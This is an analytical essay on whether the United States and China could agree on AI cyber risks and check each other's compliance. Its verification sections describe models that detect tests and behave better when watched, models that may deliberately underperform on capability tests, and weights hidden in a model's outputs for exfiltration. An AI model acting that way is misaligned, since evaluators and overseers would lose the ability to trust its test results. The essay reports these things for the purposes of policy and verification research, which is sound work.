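OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers who had been connecting to its models anyway. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned, citing the risk that they would have to share data with China's intelligence services or help its military.

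These bans also shut out Chinese defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had comparable tools. The organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but no Chinese company. A Chinese bank benefits from repairs to Linux, but nobody was using Mythos to search the bank's own software for flaws.

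The bans do not reliably keep out attackers. The spies in the 2025 campaign used Claude through its ordinary commercial service, and Khalid argues that screening by nationality would not have stopped them. Determined hackers can get false accounts, while legitimate users such as a Chinese hospital's security team are unlikely to try.

It is unclear whether Chinese software makers receive warnings when American models find flaws in their products. Security researchers customarily tell the maker privately, whatever its nationality, but the recent trend is towards caution. After hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese security companies sample attack code in advance. It suspected a leak, and Chinese rules require companies to report flaws to their government.

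Chinese models find flaws in American products too. Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some were in Android, Windows and macOS. Chinese rules allow the finders to tell Google, Microsoft and Apple. Companies in each country can now find flaws that companies in the other need to know about, and this mutual need is a better basis for a deal than goodwill. The two governments could promise not to obstruct such warnings, and neither would have to give up any chips or weights to do so.

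### Can a cyber agreement stay out of the rivalry?

Some Americans doubt there is much to agree on. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, asked Congress in April for decisive action against what he called China's illicit campaign to acquire American AI. The November House report recommends penalizing companies that copy American models. Congress could pass such measures even if Trump preferred to keep the talks calm. Trade grievances have taken time away from safety before, when arguments over chips took up much of the 2024 Geneva meeting.

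The two governments went ahead with AI talks in autumn 2026 despite disputes over copied models and chips. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying AI models in early September, and two weeks later the two governments held their first AI dialogue. Khalid had expected the accusation to be the item "most likely to poison the meeting", but the two countries still published matching promises to set up an incident channel. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi neither cancelled the meeting nor publicly made AI cooperation depend on chips. Bessent said the next day that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

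The Cold War is a longer precedent. The United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union for decades, and during that time Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their warships.

The rivalry may also leave more room for agreement than talk of a race suggests. Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. If he is right, Beijing has less reason to fear that a modest limit on the most dangerous models would make it lose to the United States.

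A narrow agreement looks possible, but the evidence for it comes from promises that required almost no sacrifice. Agreeing to set up a channel did not oblige China to withhold a model or the United States to sell a chip. Limits on open weights are different because they cannot be separated from the commercial dispute.

Even the channel is not completely separate from these disputes. Suppose one of Moonshot's agents broke into an American bank. Reporting the break-in promptly would help the bank but also give Washington evidence against a company it has already threatened with sanctions. An American laboratory would have similar concerns about China's new power to punish foreigners who endanger its networks. The companies with the most to report would therefore have good reason to keep quiet, though a written promise not to use warnings as grounds for sanctions would reduce this problem.

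## Would an agreement make each side safer, and could it be checked?

A narrow agreement on AI incidents would probably make the United States and China a little safer, because it might stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and neither country would have to give up much for it. Wider limits would help more if both countries kept them, but each would need a way to check that the other did. Today either country can read the other's published rules and test any open-weight model, but it can't reliably check what the other's armed forces and intelligence services do with AI in secret.

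### What each country could gain

The same disasters would hurt both countries. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in early November that Beijing, like Washington, does not want stray AI agents breaking into its computers and water utilities (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). According to China Daily, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological dangers and the loss of control over AI agents as shared risks.

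Sarah Kreps of Cornell University accepts that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but she thinks that their desire to use AI to compete makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This is a good argument against expecting the two governments to slow AI down together, but a much weaker one against an exchange of warnings, because that wouldn't slow either country's AI development.

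Talks also let each government learn about the other's programme. The former diplomat Jeannette Chu makes this case for the United States. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", Chow reports. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to say less at the next meeting.

An equal exchange would be easier to defend in Beijing. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. Each could then better judge whether the other was close to something catastrophically dangerous. But a list of data centres would also be useful to anyone planning to bomb or hack them.

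A third benefit would be fewer misread incidents. Zhou Bo, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, argues that uncertainty about the harm AI might do heightens fear. He wants a crisis mechanism with clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for regular contact before the first AI crisis. Contact helps only if the other side answers, and Carla Freeman doubts that Chinese officials would. Still, officials who have already agreed on what to ask and disclose should need less time to decide whether to reply.

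### What each country could lose

Any check that shows a country is complying with an agreement may also reveal something a rival can use. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare (recounted in Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

Nuclear history suggests that simple safety technology is easier to share than complex technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. More complex safety technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust, according to research by Jeffrey Ding that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises. Similarly, advice to make sure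 that a test network has no internet connection is easier to share than the software a laboratory uses to monitor its own agents.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of joint safety research. It could make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a backdoor. They compare four research fields and consider verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and joint model evaluations.

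Protocols are the easiest to cooperate on because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which the US and China still lack. Verification research carries more risk, since a partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce this risk by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. But openness can also help cheaters, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that such research "could serve as a guide for evaders".

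None of the institutions that Bucknall and colleagues list is Chinese, so their ranking may miss Beijing's concerns. A paper of 24 November has both Chinese and Western authors, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow more cooperation on cross-border risks. This shows that some Chinese scholars are willing to discuss verification, but it doesn't show that their government would admit inspectors.

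The fear of losing time is strongest in Washington. Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Even Dario Amodei, when he announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Beijing may have the opposite fear, because an agreement that froze both countries' progress would preserve an American lead.

Gan partly answers the American fear. In his model, a rival six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. But the delay lasts only twelve months, and the fear barely applies to an incident channel.

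The hardest objection to answer is that an agreement could lead a government to put less effort into protecting itself, because it believes the agreement protects it, when the agreement may be worth very little. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), published before the September summit, predicted little agreement. On the Chinese side, Zheng Lefeng doubts that two countries could contain the misuse of AI even if they tried. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact need not depend on trust. She calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Her argument answers the objection only for promises that somebody can check.

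### When is a promise worth keeping?

Suppose a government cares only about its own advantage. It will keep a promise when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost of being caught, is greater than the gain from cheating:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A country caught cheating might face sanctions, retaliation or the loss of the agreement itself. As an invented example, cheating might bring a gain of 10 and being caught a loss of 40. Cheating would then leave the country worse off on average if the chance of being caught exceeded 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If being caught also wiped out the gain, the threshold would fall to 20%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, only enough that a country would expect to lose by cheating.

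The result changes if cheating can secretly and quickly give one side a decisive advantage. If inspectors have a 40% chance of catching a cheat within a year, the same search effort gives them only about a 12% chance of catching one that needs just three months to win. The winner may also be too strong to punish, or the prize may be worth more than any punishment.

| Situation | Gain | Cost if caught | Chance of being caught in time | Expected cost | Does the promise hold? |
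|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating pays off after a year | 10 | 40 | 40% | 16 | Yes |
| Cheating pays off after three months | 10 | 40 | 12% | 4.8 | No |
| The winner can shrug off most of the punishment | 10 | 15 | 40% | 6 | No |
| The prize is decisive | 50 | 40 | 40% | 16 | No, even if detection were certain |

Hiding an AI incident is closest to the case in the first row. A company that stays silent avoids some embarrassment and perhaps a fine, and the victim may still trace the intruder months later. Secret access to an enemy's power grid is more like the case in the last row, because its military value in a war over Taiwan could outweigh the harm from any sanctions imposed beforehand.

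### How time weakens an agreement

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works this out for a much bigger promise, a three-year pause in developing advanced AI. In his example, a country scores 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if it is caught in time and the race resumes. Cheating no longer raises its expected score once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

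The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need twelve months to overtake the leader in secret at the start, but less than six after two years. Monitoring would then have to be about twice as intensive to deter cheating, and neither country would pay for that. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. It would last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if monitoring cost twice as much.

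A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the original cost of monitoring. This matters because Chinese open models were only a few months behind on hacking tests in 2026, although China has fewer of the best chips.

Gan says he had no evidence to guide some of the central values in his model, so its 19-month figure is not a forecast. The model also leaves out the secrets that monitoring would expose, which makes agreement look easier than it is. Monitoring can deter cheating without reliably preventing it. At Gan's minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

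The largest disagreement is about whether a country gains by cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build AI that surpasses humans is self-defeating, because winning would not make the winner safe. Each country would then prefer that both hold back and would need to know only that the other was doing so, so a treaty would need little enforcement. Gan assumes the opposite, giving the successful cheat a score of 3.2 and the faithful partner 2.5. The optimistic view seems right for stray AI agents, since neither government gains from an accident, but Gan's assumption fits military hacking much better.

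Real governments also act in ways that are neither clear compliance nor clear violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that suspicious behaviour ranges from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. A country that refuses one inspection may be cheating, or it may be hiding something unrelated. The other country has to decide whether to abandon the agreement over the refusal.

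### Published policies and open models

A promise to publish a document is the easiest kind to check. If both governments agreed that developers must publish safety policies, either could read them the same day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also proposes keeping records of who tested a model, what the tests covered, which risks remained and when the next review was due. Such records would reveal almost nothing that a company wants to hide. But a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. The American testing framework would fail even this easy check, because the White House has not published it.

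Open-weight models allow a much better check. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 in July without needing access to Moonshot's computers. The developer reveals nothing beyond what it has already published, though the testers may give away their own methods if they report the results in detail.

A tester with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. Many models can tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. That method requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

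A developer can still evade the check by publishing a weak model and keeping a stronger one, and a customer can remove the safeguards soon after a model passes. Americans can test China's leading open models, but Chinese officials can't download Claude to test it the same way. China is unlikely to be satisfied for long with an agreement that only the United States can check.

### Tests on closed models

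To check a closed model owned by a company in one country, testers from the other country would need some access to it. They could send the model questions over the internet or work in a guarded room at the company. Both sides would first have to agree on what to test, such as whether the model can take over a simulated company network without help.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that are easy to confuse. Testers must check that their results are accurate and that they have been given the right model. Without the second check, a company could submit a harmless version and sell, or quietly use, a more dangerous one. The company could register a digital fingerprint of the tested model, but an inspector would still have to confirm that the company's computers were running that model and no other.

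In such tests, the company exposes its model to people who may work with a foreign intelligence service, and the testers reveal which attacks they consider important. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations a harder area for cooperation partly because techniques for getting the best performance out of a model during a test can also improve the model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and developers later built the technique into some of their models. Tests for false or biased answers would be safer to share than tests for hacking, but the two governments would learn little from them about the danger that led them to negotiate.

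A closed model can also mislead honest testers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. But another study it cites found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. The problem is probably worse for tests of a model's intentions than for tests of its skill. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but one that fails may be unable to or may be holding back.

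### Protection of model weights

Thieves who copied the weights of a closed model could use it as freely as a published one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies may not stop sophisticated attackers. Each country could promise to protect the weights of models that are especially good at hacking.

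Inspectors could compare a company's defences with an agreed standard without seeing the weights. Special hardware could eventually do some of this checking. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes devices that would hold the weights and limit who can use them, so that a company could prove it was keeping its promises. Software can also look for theft in progress. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a separate server check a model's answers for pieces of the weights hidden in them, but says that this cannot protect a model by itself.

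An inspector who learns how a laboratory protects its model weights also learns how they might be stolen, and the inspector's government may be the most likely to steal them. A company could also easily evade the rules by showing inspectors a well-guarded copy while keeping another on a poorly guarded server. No inspection can prove that nobody has copied the weights.

But this promise needs little inspection as long as a model stays closed. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, whatever the US promises China. A company that plans to publish its weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai do, has no such incentive.

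### Large computing sites

Very large data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for AI treaties, concludes that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that draws this much power needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size.

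Smaller sites look ordinary, since a building with 1,000 such chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The 10,000-chip figure rests on that single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

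Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because a few companies make the essential parts.

Finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to learn more: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They think the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. A country could probably still evade the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems.

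Researchers are working on that list. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one Nvidia H200, including periods when it was secretly training a model while supposedly answering customers. Because the measurements come from a single chip in a cooperative laboratory, they do not show that the method would work in a data centre whose owner wants to deceive inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records everything entering and leaving a data centre, so that a separate set of computers can replay the work and compare the answers. The proposal does not cover hidden transmitters, which inspectors would have to find themselves.

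Each side would also have to trust the equipment used to check compliance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Neither government is likely to accept having its own compliance monitored by the other country's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rightly argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors may learn what hardware and security systems a site uses, so each country would have to want the agreement a great deal to let them in.

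Counting chips works for checking a limit on training very large models, but not a promise about hacking, because a downloaded model needs only a few chips to run. Even for training, the limits experts propose differ by a factor of a thousand. One proposal would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100 chips, far too few for a satellite to detect.

### Secret military use

Software has no physical features for inspectors to measure, such as a nuclear warhead's radiation or a missile's size and shape. It can also be changed soon after an inspection. Even if an inspector confirmed that a Chinese or American command system required an officer to approve every attack, a programmer could remove that step the next day.

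*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that today's commitments rely on countries checking themselves. It suggests limits on the computing power used for military AI, which inspectors might be able to enforce. Such limits could work for a system that needed a large data centre, but they would not reveal what a small hacking unit was doing with an ordinary server.

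In practice, each country would have to rely on spies, defectors and evidence left behind by attacks to check whether the other was complying. The record is discouraging, since Volt Typhoon was inside some American networks for years before US agencies reported it. Evidence from an attack also comes too late to prevent it, and investigators may disagree about who was responsible. Inspection would reveal more in this area than in any other, because each country would have to show a rival how its weapons work. Neither government is likely to accept that to verify the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described in November, and without an agreed text an inspector would not know what to look for.

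### Which promises could each side check today?

The table applies these methods to promises the two governments have made or experts have proposed to them. "Partly" means one side could catch some violations but could not be confident of catching most.

| Promise | Can the other side check it today? | What would remain a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hold talks and open an incident channel | Yes | Whether the other side says everything it knows |
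| Publish safety policies and a definition of an AI incident | Yes | Whether anyone follows them |
| Put safeguards on open-weight models | Yes, at the time of release | What people do with downloaded copies |
| Report AI incidents promptly | Partly, if the victim notices and traces the intruder | Incidents that nobody else discovers |
| Test closed models for hacking ability | Only with access that neither country has agreed to give | Whether the tested model is the one in use |
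| Protect the weights of closed models | Hardly | Almost everything, though companies have their own reasons to do it |
| Limit the largest training runs | Partly, because large sites are visible | What the chips are doing, and smaller or hidden sites |
| Keep AI-run attacks away from hospitals, banks and nuclear command | Only after an attack | Preparations and secret access |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | No | Everything |

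The two governments could therefore start with the first three promises, and add incident reports once they have defined an incident. Tests on closed models would be the most useful next step, but American companies would have to give Chinese testers some access to models they do not sell in China.

A promise that depends on trust can still be worth making if breaking it brings no real advantage, as with a promise to keep AI agents out of nuclear command systems. A promise to stay out of each other's power grids depends just as much on trust, but both armed forces have a strong reason to break it.
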